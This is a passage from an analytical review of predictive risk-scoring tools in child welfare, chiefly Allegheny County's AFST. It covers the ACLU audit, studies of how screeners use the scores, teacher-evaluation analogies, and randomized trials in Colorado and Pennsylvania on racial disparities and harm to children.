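By contrast, 64.3 per cent of the reports that the county must investigate allege physical maltreatment. Poor supervision can lead to accidents, so injury records have some bearing on neglect. But a child who is hungry, lives in an unsafe home or misses months of school may never visit a hospital with an injury. The hospital study therefore counters the objection best for physical harm and self-harm. Much of the objection still applies to neglect, which makes up most of the AFST's work.

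### The ACLU audit

The ACLU conducted its audit with the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The county gave them anonymized records very similar to those used to build version 2, the weights of several models, and three months of data from the tool's use in early 2021. Outside researchers rarely get such good access to a working model. Most of the analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021, which the audit calls version 2.1. The ACLU is a campaigning organization that openly criticizes the child-welfare system, but many of its findings are calculations that others could repeat with the same data.

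When the auditors looked at children individually, Black and non-Black families had similar shares of most scores, except 1 and 20. The gap widened when they gave each household its highest score, as the county does. Under the county's rules, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of others. The audit counts a household as Black if the records list at least one person on the report as Black. Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size, so larger families do not explain the gap.

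The audit gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the teenager's score makes the whole family high risk. The county can reasonably defend using the highest score, because a visit concerns the whole household and staff had to assess every child on a report long before the AFST existed. That does not explain why the developers generally reported the model's accuracy child by child when screeners receive one result per family. When the auditors measured performance in the way the county uses the tool, they found that accuracy was sometimes lower, and racial differences larger.

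The second set of findings concerns the records. Several variables mark a person permanently for having once been in a public system, and these marks are more common in Black households:

| At least one person on the report has ever | Black households | Other households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Been on juvenile probation | 27 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Been in the county jail | 65 per cent | 40 per cent |
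| Been eligible for certain public benefits | 97 per cent | 80 per cent |

Version 1 used the benefits variables, but version 2.1 did not. A parent who spent one night in jail twenty years ago cannot remove the record of it, even if they were not convicted.

The auditors then refitted the model without some of these variables. Removing the juvenile probation records lowered the accuracy measure only from 0.739 to 0.737, but cut the share of affected families in the high-risk category by more than 10 per cent. Removing all the permanent marks also gave 0.737. The county could therefore have left out this information with almost no loss on its own measure of performance.

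Leaving out the permanent marks would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among reports that named five or more people, the model recommended investigation for 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the marks, the gap was still 15.6 points, evidently because other variables carry much of the same information.

The remaining gap is a bias against Black households unless their higher scores reflect greater danger to their children, and the audit has no independent measure of that danger. The auditors acknowledge this and decline to judge whether the tool is "fair", because the outcome it predicts is an action by the agency. The same limitation applies to their refitted models, whose accuracy is also measured against placement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule suggests leaving out juvenile probation if it affects how the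 system treats a family but is unrelated to harm, and the placement data alone cannot show whether that is the case.

The findings on disability concern behavioural-health records, which cover mental-health care and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Version 2.1 used three variables based on these records. The auditors found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used these services, and such use raised the score by 0 to 3 points. A family that scores 16 could therefore become high risk because a parent once sought treatment. HRDAG (2023) warns that the tool may "forever flag parents with disabilities".

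Use of a service is an imperfect sign of disability, because many people who receive short-term treatment are not disabled. The data also come only from public services, so a parent who pays a private therapist usually leaves no record. The variable therefore partly measures who relies on public care. Refitting the model without the behavioural-health records changed its accuracy by less than 0.01, but the version in use when the audit appeared included specific diagnoses, as version 1 had.

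The audit also points out that the developers made some choices informally. In their 2017 report, they described the threshold for including a variable in version 1 as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error". Such choices are common in statistical work, and any threshold would have been somewhat arbitrary, but this one could determine whether a parent's diagnosis or past use of benefits counted against the family. That makes it a decision for public officials as much as for statisticians.

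The auditors asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received none when they published. In its 2024 research summary, the county defended the AFST mainly by citing studies of its effects. The county believes the tool has reduced racial disparities. Those effects are relevant to whether the county should keep the tool, but they do not answer the auditors' question of why the model should include records that barely improve its predictions.

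### An inquiry in Washington and tools elsewhere

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organizations come to abandon algorithms, cites an Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the AFST. Scrutiny is not a finding that the county broke the law. The county did not withdraw the tool in response and still describes it as part of its intake process.

Oregon withdrew its tool. The state Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Report* explains that the model estimated the probability that a child would be removed from home, become involved in a future investigation, or both. Investigation is a weaker label than placement because the agency's own screeners decide whether to investigate. Allegheny's developers chose placement partly to avoid the feedback this creates.

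Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon officials stopped using the tool after critics raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and that California abandoned plans for a predictive tool partly because of similar concerns. Concerns about racial equity can therefore influence whether a government adopts or keeps such a tool, but these decisions are not evidence that either tool was biased.

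Other places have continued to use predictive tools. The ACLU reports that child-welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using them by 2021. The county's 2024 summary lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the users of similar systems.

The summary also describes a test in California that compared a model like the AFST with Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Researchers took the 7 per cent of children whom the model rated riskiest and an equally large group whom the checklist rated riskiest:

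| What happened later | Model's group | Checklist's group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placement in foster care | 74.9 per cent | 50.3 per cent |
| Three more reports | 29.5 per cent | 12.7 per cent |
| A confirmed allegation of abuse | 33.0 per cent | 12.8 per cent |

The model was clearly better at finding children who would have further contact with the agency. Agreement across three outcomes is stronger evidence than placement alone, since people outside the agency make many of the reports. But all three outcomes come from child-protection records, so they could be recorded more often for a family that officials and neighbours watch more closely, even if it treats its children no worse.

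## Interviews and observation of child-welfare workers

Records can show that a call screener ignored a score, but not what the screener thought the score meant or what the caller had said. In July 2021, five years after the AFST was introduced, researchers visited the county's call-screening office. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, and seven of these led to a recommendation made with the tool. Two supervisors made 14 final decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes.

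*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combines interviews from the same visits with an analysis of the county's records. Both papers describe the same 13 people, so their interviews do not independently confirm each other.

### Danger now or foster care within two years

The screeners had some awareness that the score predicted removal from home within two years, although one supervisor worried that they might read "risk" as immediate danger. They were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. One said that screeners ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents have drug or alcohol problems. An empty fridge may call for a visit this week even if a court is unlikely to remove the child in the next two years, and a family's history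 can make removal fairly likely even when the current report is trivial. One screener said that the two-year risk sometimes didn't feel "super relevant" to the decision.

Four screeners and one supervisor also doubted that placement was a good sign of abuse or neglect. Some children enter care because they have fallen out with a parent and refuse to go home. One screener believed most placements were of this kind, a claim Cheng and colleagues did not check. In other families there are real safety concerns, but removing the child would be the wrong response. Another screener said the county's involvement itself raises the chance of removal, because only the county can remove a child.

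This mismatch is partly deliberate. One of Allegheny County DHS's stated aims for the tool is to help screeners miss fewer conditions that may contribute to future maltreatment. In 2018 one of its deputy directors attributed the screeners' focus on the present to a lack of trust in the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that trust was only part of the explanation. Some workers rejected the idea that long-term risk should decide whom the county investigates, while others accepted it but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with what they had just heard.

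A more accurate model of placement would not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what the decision is for. The county's position is also reasonable, since a screener who considers only the current allegation can miss neglect that builds up over years of minor reports.

### Details from the call

The researchers heard about or watched several cases in which screeners disagreed with the score because of something the model did not take into account:

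| Score | What the screener knew | What the screener wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The report included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child | No investigation |
| 20 | The child was already in custody, so visiting the family would achieve little | No investigation |
| Low | The caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child | Investigation |
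| Low enough for the default to be no investigation | A mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental-health medicine, and an earlier report had said the same | Investigation |
| 11 | The report combined alleged drug use, young children, serious dental problems and recent truancy | Investigation |

Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Repeated reports can raise a family's score even when they come from parents retaliating against each other in a custody dispute. The allegation types added in version 2 are too broad to capture such details, since "Parent/Child Conflict" covers both a shouting match and much more serious conflict. In all these cases the screeners had relevant information that the model lacked. Neither paper reports what later happened to the children, so we can't tell whether the screeners used that information well.

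Screeners also tried to correct for the model's faults without knowing how it worked. The county told them little because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. They learned by betting on scores and by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Many of their guesses were right, but one supervisor still believed that public assistance raised scores, although the county had dropped those records in 2018. A screener who discounts a high score for that reason is correcting an error that no longer exists. Another worker said that allegations had no effect, then saw a score rise after adding new ones.

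### Pressure to agree with the score

Several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgement. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings, and supervisors had to explain each one in writing. One worker said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers could send comments on scores that seemed wrong, but some gave up because the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

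People are not always good judges of how much a score affects them. One screener said the AFST had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that makes investigation the default. The researchers could discover this only by watching. So when a decision in the county's records matches the score, the worker may not have agreed with the score.

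Some workers found the score useful. All four supervisors and some screeners consulted it when they were unsure or short of time. One screener gave it more weight when their own values might distort their judgement, for example when a report described a dirty house. Workers found mid-range scores (about 10 to 14) hard to interpret and generally ignored them.

### The racial gap with and without the workers

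Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had used the score alone to decide which children to investigate, assuming a threshold of 15 or more. This rule would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the workers' actual decisions.

The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors, including several identification numbers for the same child, and supplied a better dataset. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), they repeated every calculation. The corrected gaps were 17.9 points for the score and 7.1 for the workers. Their counts of children at each risk level also allow a comparison with other rules:

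| Who is investigated | Black children | White children | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who scores 10 or more | 89.7 per cent | 75.8 per cent | 13.9 points | 1.18 |
| Everyone who scores 15 or more | 67.9 per cent | 50.0 per cent | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| Only "mandatory" cases (placement score of 18 or more) | 32.5 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 11.7 points | 1.56 |
| Workers' actual choices | 50.2 per cent | 43.1 per cent | 7.1 points | 1.16 |

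The workers' gap is the smallest in every comparison, but how much smaller depends heavily on the rule and the measure. By the ratio, investigating everyone who scores 10 or more is barely worse than the workers' decisions, although the county would have to visit most of the families reported to it.

Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 because the tool's "high risk" band begins there and because the rule would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions did. The second reason no longer holds in the corrected data, where the rule screens in about 59 per cent of Black and white children and the workers screened in 47 per cent. A higher cut-off would make the comparison fairer. It would probably reduce the workers' advantage somewhat, because only one cut-off between 10 and 20 produced a larger gap than 15 did in the original data. It would be unlikely to remove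 the advantage, because the workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off the researchers tried.

The comparison is also with a policy that the county never adopted. Before the AFST, the workers' gap was 7.8 points, almost the same as afterwards. Call screeners did depart from the score far more than the doctors in the health audit, who barely changed the racial make-up of the patients the algorithm selected.

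Workers can narrow a gap without correcting any bias. If they had tossed a coin for each report, the expected gap would have been zero. The original data suggest that loose adherence to the score explains much of the result. Workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child on either side of the cut-off. They screened in about 68 per cent of Black children and 65 per cent of white children who scored 15 or more, and about 45 and 40 per cent of those who scored lower. These rates do not fit the simple explanation that workers overrode high scores mainly for Black families. They also do not prove that workers treated Black families more harshly, because more of the high-scoring Black children were in the mandatory category.

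Workers gave several reasons for disagreeing with the score. Six screeners and three supervisors thought it was too high for families with a long history of public services, criminal records or earlier reports, and too low for families without such a history. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Five screeners believed people report Black families more readily. One of them, reviewing the case of a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, thought the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Others said they never considered race, and one supervisor described the narrower racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

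These explanations are plausible, but the workers gave them at least three years after the decisions in the data, and by then a newer version of the tool was in use. The researchers had also shown them figures on the racial gap before asking about fairness. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since some of the difference may reflect greater need.

### Whose decisions were more accurate

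The correction also changed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the score alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and the workers were right for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the score and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

The definition of accuracy is a bigger problem than the data. A decision to investigate counted as right only if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. If a screener sends an investigator to a home with no food, the family gets help and nobody reports it again, that decision counts as a mistake. The figures for how the score would have performed are also based on what happened after the workers' decisions, although an investigation can change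 whether a child enters care.

Cheng and colleagues compare this to judging workers on a game they are not playing. The interviews reveal a mismatch between the workers' goal and the model's label, which no accuracy figure would show. But they cannot show that the workers achieve that goal, because nobody measured how often they judged immediate danger correctly, with or without the score.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

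A software fault let researchers study how screeners respond to incorrect scores. From August 2016 until late 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen, using data on 11,802 reports.

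Workers screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. They overrode mistaken marks more often than mandatory marks overall, but more than half of the mistaken marks still led to an investigation.

The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose recalculated score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Cases that should have been mandatory were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Among the children in the 11 to 15 band whom the county investigated, investigators later opened a case for over half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the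 others.

This is good evidence that the screeners did not blindly obey the tool. It is weaker evidence of the quality of their judgement, because a score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. The screeners could still look up the correct records, so they could notice a history that the tool had missed. A correctly calculated score may also be wrong about the danger to a child, and the fault provides no evidence on whether screeners can recognize that. The agency itself decides whether to open a case, so that decision is not an independent check either.

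Some recalculated scores also differed from the originals because the county's information about the adults in a case had changed since the report, for example about who the alleged perpetrator was. An investigation can reveal such facts, so it may sometimes have caused the higher recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

The screeners' ability to catch errors may also have weakened since then. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the AFST existed. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in 2021 had never done the job without it. Workers also said they disagreed with the score less often than before.

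### Parents and workers elsewhere

The Allegheny interviews did not include families, who cannot override a score. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child welfare. Of the 32 who answered a survey question about current predictive models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral.

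Several participants objected to the data on the same grounds as critics of the AFST's label. The head of a private agency said that six open cases meant child protection had failed to help a family six times: "It's measuring the system". A parent described calling a domestic violence hotline for help and then losing her child after an investigation. A model that counts that history against her treats a request for help as a sign of danger. Some participants wanted agencies to use the same data to evaluate their own work, or to advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family. The few who favoured predictive models thought the models might reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

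The survey numbers are weak evidence about parents or workers in general. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited 13 participants through an organization for affected parents that also trains parent advocates. Only one participant described themselves as a former foster youth. Adults who as children waited too long for someone to intervene might see the risks differently, and their views are largely missing.

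More recent fieldwork supports some of what the Allegheny screeners said. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to such tools.

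Transcripts don't rely on people remembering decisions from years ago. However, Wildeman describes the caseworkers' explanations as rationalizations, and a caseworker who has already made up their mind can easily find a fault in a score that disagrees. To learn whether access to a score changes what happens to children, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without the score, as the Colorado field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) does.

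## What changed when the scores were used

Caseworkers may find reasons to discount a score and still make better decisions because they saw it. Suppose that 100 of the children reported to a county are in danger, and that screeners without a score send investigators to 50 of them. A score with a poor label detects only some kinds of danger, but seeing it leads the screeners to look harder at each family's history, and they now reach 60, so the flawed score has helped ten children. Even a perfect measure of danger would help nobody if screeners ignored it, already had the information, or had nothing useful to offer the family. The patients in the Camden trial had very great needs, but the programme did not reduce their readmissions.

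To measure the effect of a score, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it and decide which outcome counts as success. If they choose the label the model was trained to predict, the score can appear to succeed even when that label is a poor measure of what decision-makers care about.

### Teachers on either side of a cut-off

Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff (2015) studied Washington's IMPACT system by comparing teachers just below the "effective" rating with teachers just above it. Those just below could lose their jobs if they missed the rating again the following year. The two groups had scored about the same on the district's measure, so any difference in what they did next was probably due to the threat of dismissal. Teachers just below the cut-off were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed raised their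 performance by 0.27 standard deviations.

The threat clearly changed what teachers did. It is harder to tell whether their teaching improved, because the study measured performance by the IMPACT score itself. A teacher could raise that score by teaching better or by doing whatever observers were looking for. Most of the district's teachers had no value-added score, so the study is mainly evidence about high-stakes evaluation in general. It also covers only teachers near the cut-off.

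Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues studied the reforms nationally. Because states introduced new evaluation systems in different years, they could compare pupils in states that had already changed their systems with pupils in states that had not. On average the reforms had no effect. The estimates are precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in test scores and 1 percentage point in high-school graduation or college enrolment. A national average can hide local successes, and states were changing other school policies in the same years. But the reforms did not raise test scores even though many of the new systems rewarded teachers for them, which should have made gains on this measure more likely.

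### How New York's teachers responded to a tenure rule

Before 2009–10, nearly all teachers in New York City received tenure after three years. The district then began to consider value-added scores in these decisions, and the share of teachers who received tenure fell by 30 percentage points. Dinerstein and Opper (2022), in *Screening with Multitasking*, compared teachers who were working towards tenure before and after the change. To account for anything else that affected the city's schools in those years, they used teachers who already had tenure and so had no new incentive.

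The untenured teachers' value-added rose by 0.015 to 0.033 standard deviations of pupils' scores, depending on the method. But their effects fell on outcomes that did not count towards tenure, including pupils' grades, attendance and test results in later years. The teachers had apparently moved effort away from lasting or untested skills and towards the current year's test. Anyone who judged the policy by that test alone would have thought it a success. The gain in value-added also disappeared once teachers had tenure.

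Dinerstein and Opper show why this response can make value-added a better guide to who should get tenure. Suppose that teachers spend one hour a day on tested material and one on other skills, and choose how to spend a third hour. They care equally about both kinds of learning. In an hour, teacher J can produce 10 points of tested learning or 4 points of other learning. Teacher K can produce 11 points of tested learning or 14 points of other learning.

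| | Tested learning | Other learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J, with or without warning | 20 | 4 |
| K, without warning that tests will decide tenure | 11 | 28 |
| K, with warning | 22 | 14 |

If the district bases tenure on test results without warning anyone, J outscores K 20 to 11, although K is better at both kinds of teaching. If the district gives warning, K spends the free hour on tested material and outscores J 22 to 20. During the trial period, K's pupils gain 11 points of tested learning but lose 14 points of other learning. Afterwards K returns to the old routine, and the district has kept the better teacher.

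The argument depends on the best all-round teachers being the most willing to change. In the model, this holds if teachers value their jobs about equally, want much the same things for pupils as the district does, and find it easier to shift their effort the better they are at the work the scores don't count. The data fit this prediction, since the teachers with the best effects on the uncounted outcomes raised their value-added scores the most.

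Dinerstein and Opper then considered a rule that gives tenure to the 67 per cent of teachers with the highest value-added. The teachers' response changed the tenure decision for only 4 per cent of them, but it improved the tenured group's effect on the uncounted outcomes by 7.7 per cent of a standard deviation and lowered the group's value-added by less than 1 per cent. Dinerstein and Opper estimate that the response recovered 28 per cent of what the district loses by seeing only part of each teacher's work.

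That figure compares an announced policy with one that takes teachers by surprise, so it does not show that a district should use value-added scores. Depending on the estimate, teachers would have to stay for 3.5 to 45 years after tenure before better selection made up for what pupils lost in the meantime, and few careers would be long enough to reach the upper estimate. The study's chief weakness is that even its uncounted outcomes are ones that schools record. If teachers also spent less time encouraging curiosity or kindness, the study would detect neither that loss nor any later benefit.

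### Allegheny County before and after the AFST

Allegheny County commissioned an independent evaluation of the first version of the AFST. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children in discretionary reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. The evaluation mainly used an interrupted time series, which involves extending the earlier trend and checking whether later results depart from it.

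A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the agency took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. By this definition, decisions to investigate became more accurate after the county introduced the tool, though part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children the county investigated had been falling, but it stopped falling once the tool was in use.

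The first measure depends heavily on the agency's own decisions. A second report is more independent, but when a child has one, the screener is counted as right if they chose to investigate and wrong if they did not. That makes sense if a second report means the child was in danger all along, but less sense if the investigation failed to help.

The county changed other rules at the same time. It had required workers to visit certain families, including every family with a child under 7, before deciding whether to open an investigation. It lowered that age to 4. Most of the small loss of accuracy among children who were not investigated occurred in those aged 4 to 6, the ages the rule no longer covered. The change in the age rule may therefore explain the loss better than the score does. A before-and-after comparison can only estimate the combined effect of the score and the rule changes.

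Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, studied how the racial gap in investigations changed, using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They classified a report as Black if it listed at least one Black child and as white if it listed white children but no Black ones. Before the AFST, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate Black reports than white ones. After the tool was introduced, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. Without any adjustment, the investigation rate fell by 4.0 points for Black reports and 0.7 points for white ones.

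The largest change came among reports that scored 18 or more, for which investigation is the default. The county began investigating more of these reports, and the increase was greater for white families. The gap between Black and white families in this group fell by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. This suggests that screeners had been dismissing reports about white families with troubling histories more often than reports about similar Black families, and that the default made screeners treat the two groups more alike. The gap at high scores stayed narrower, but the overall gap widened again in later years.

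The racial gap in foster care removals also narrowed. Before the AFST, reports about Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and that gap fell by 1.9 points. Something else in the county might have reduced it, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared discretionary reports with reports of abuse that the county must investigate whatever the score. The gap for discretionary reports fell by 1.7 points relative to the gap for those reports, which is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators do not see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families they visited.

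Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reached a less favourable result on race. They found that investigations stopped falling and that this change was more marked for Black children, which implies that the county investigated more Black children than the earlier trend predicted. The two results can be compatible. Suppose the investigation rate for Black children was 56, 54, 52 and 50 per cent in the four years before the tool, and 50 per cent in each of the two years after it. The trend predicted 48 and 46 per cent for those two years, so the later average is 3 points below the earlier average of 53 but 3 points above the predicted average of 47.

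Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the Black and white trends were similar before 2016, which supports their comparison. The two evaluations disagree about whether screeners became more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change among 11 screeners and warned that this was probably too few to detect one. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who studied 29 screeners over a longer period, found that racial gaps varied less from one screener to another.

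### Success measured with the model's own label

Narrowing the racial gap could leave children worse off if, for instance, the county stopped investigating Black families who needed help. To check this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* was a report that the county did not investigate, although a child entered foster care within six months. A *false positive* was an investigation that did not lead to a foster care placement within six months or, under a second definition, one that did not confirm any allegation.

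| Share of discretionary reports | Before the AFST | After the AFST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False negatives, white | 1.50 per cent | 1.17 per cent |
| False negatives, Black | 3.02 per cent | 2.70 per cent |
| No placement after investigation, white | 37.0 per cent | 35.6 per cent |
| No placement after investigation, Black | 42.8 per cent | 41.2 per cent |
| No confirmed allegation after investigation, white | 21.7 per cent | 17.8 per cent |
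| No confirmed allegation after investigation, Black | 24.8 per cent | 20.2 per cent |

Every kind of mistake became less common in both groups. False positives rose among the reports that the county must investigate, so a general change in county practice is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the AFST predicts placement within two years, and placement within six months is nearly the same outcome. Screeners who pay attention to a prediction of placement should get better at anticipating placement, whether or not placement is a good sign of danger.

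Suppose that families of types M and N both have 20 children in danger per 100 families. When the county investigates, courts remove children from 15 of every 100 type M families and 5 of every 100 type N families. The county has time for 200 investigations. Without a score, it visits 100 families of each type, which leads to 20 removals. If it uses a score trained on removals, it visits 200 type M families, which leads to 30 removals. The share of investigations that end in removal rises from 10 to 15 per cent, but investigators reach 40 children in danger in both cases.

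Rittenhouse and colleagues treat a placement after a dismissed report as a sign that the child suffered severe maltreatment at home. They use the same proxy to estimate how much of the racial gap in investigations is unwarranted, and get 9 to 10 per cent before the AFST and 6 to 7 per cent after it. If courts and investigators remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, these figures are too low. The findings on who gets investigated do not depend on the proxy, so they are more secure than those on whether children benefited.

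### The randomized trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report the most informative test in *Better Together?* (latest version February 2026). The test covered 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. The county's tool has the same label and scale as the AFST. It relies mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the current allegation.

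Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, read out the reports and decided together which families to investigate. A lottery determined whether the team could see a family's scores. Workers did not have to look at the scores or follow them, but they noted a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. A trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which *Better Together?* also describes, instead drew a new lottery by team and day, so a family could change groups between reports. If each report has an even chance of a score, 75 per cent of families with two reports and 88 per cent of those with three will have had a score at least once, which leaves few never-scored families for a clean comparison. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. It found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation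 rates, but was too small to detect effects on children. It appears to be the year-long trial that, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit into one index: emergency or other urgent admissions, injuries, emergency visits that good care could have prevented, drug exposure, assault or self-harm, and maltreatment confirmed by a doctor. They standardized each kind and weighted all six equally so that common visits would not dominate the index.

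These records avoid most of the circularity in the Allegheny studies, because the county does not decide whether a child breaks an arm. If a score only led investigators to families whose children courts tend to remove, removals would rise and injuries would stay the same. An investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old problem, so the researchers ignored hospital visits in the first 30 days. Records of preventable emergencies, such as some asthma attacks, capture a little of the neglect that injury records miss.

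Access to the scores had these effects:

| Outcome | Change with scores | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index of harm | Down by 0.05 standard deviations | p = 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury | Down by 21 per cent | p = 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1 per cent on the index | Down by 60 per cent | p = 0.004, not a planned test |
| Share of children investigated | No significant change from about 30 per cent | |

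A p-value of 0.046 means that chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no benefit to a reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. Much of the evidence comes from few cases, since the fall in the worst 1 per cent amounts to about 20 children. The researchers had planned to study these kinds of hospital visit, but not the combined index. An earlier version of the paper, with hospital data for 3,431 children, reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries.

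Parents who fear another report might also avoid hospitals, and the drop in visits would look like a fall in harm. The earlier version tested for this and found that the scores made no difference to total visits or to visits for cancer or COVID-19.

### Better choices without following the score

The chance that workers investigated a child was about the same at every score, with or without the tool. Many high-scoring families already had an open case or had recently been investigated, and state law requires workers to act on some allegations however low the score.

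The teams chose different children to investigate when they had access to scores. Among the children they decided not to investigate, the index of harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with scores than without. The lottery had made the two groups equally at risk beforehand, and the agency did not investigate these children after the first report, so the teams must have become better at recognizing who was safe. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators also found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the teams had scores, compared with 6 per cent when they did not. This check is less independent because the investigators work for the agency, but they did not normally know the score.

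Grimon and Mills think the scores freed workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. When teams had a score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

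If this explanation is right, the score helped because it summarized the records quickly, and what it predicted may have mattered little. The researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have drawn workers' attention to the family's history. Distinguishing these explanations would require a trial in which some teams see a prediction of removal and others see a prediction of something else, such as injury.

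The trial also gives some reason not to rely on the score more heavily. Among children who scored 20 but whom the county did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the scores and only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who saw the scores were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so requiring them to investigate the rest would have gained little.

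Grimon and Mills also simulated a county that investigates the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, children did no better than when workers used the tool freely. The workers could consider the allegation, and perhaps also whether a visit would help, while the score predicted only the risk of removal.

The findings on race are much weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for all four together, which the researchers have since traced to an error in how their software ran the test. Without scores, low-risk Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-risk children, a gap that nearly vanished with scores. But only about 170 children in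 the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, or about ten families at the trial's average of 2.24 children per report.

### Trials in other counties

A second large trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly varied whether supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For children at the highest predicted risk, showing the score increased foster-care placements and services. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

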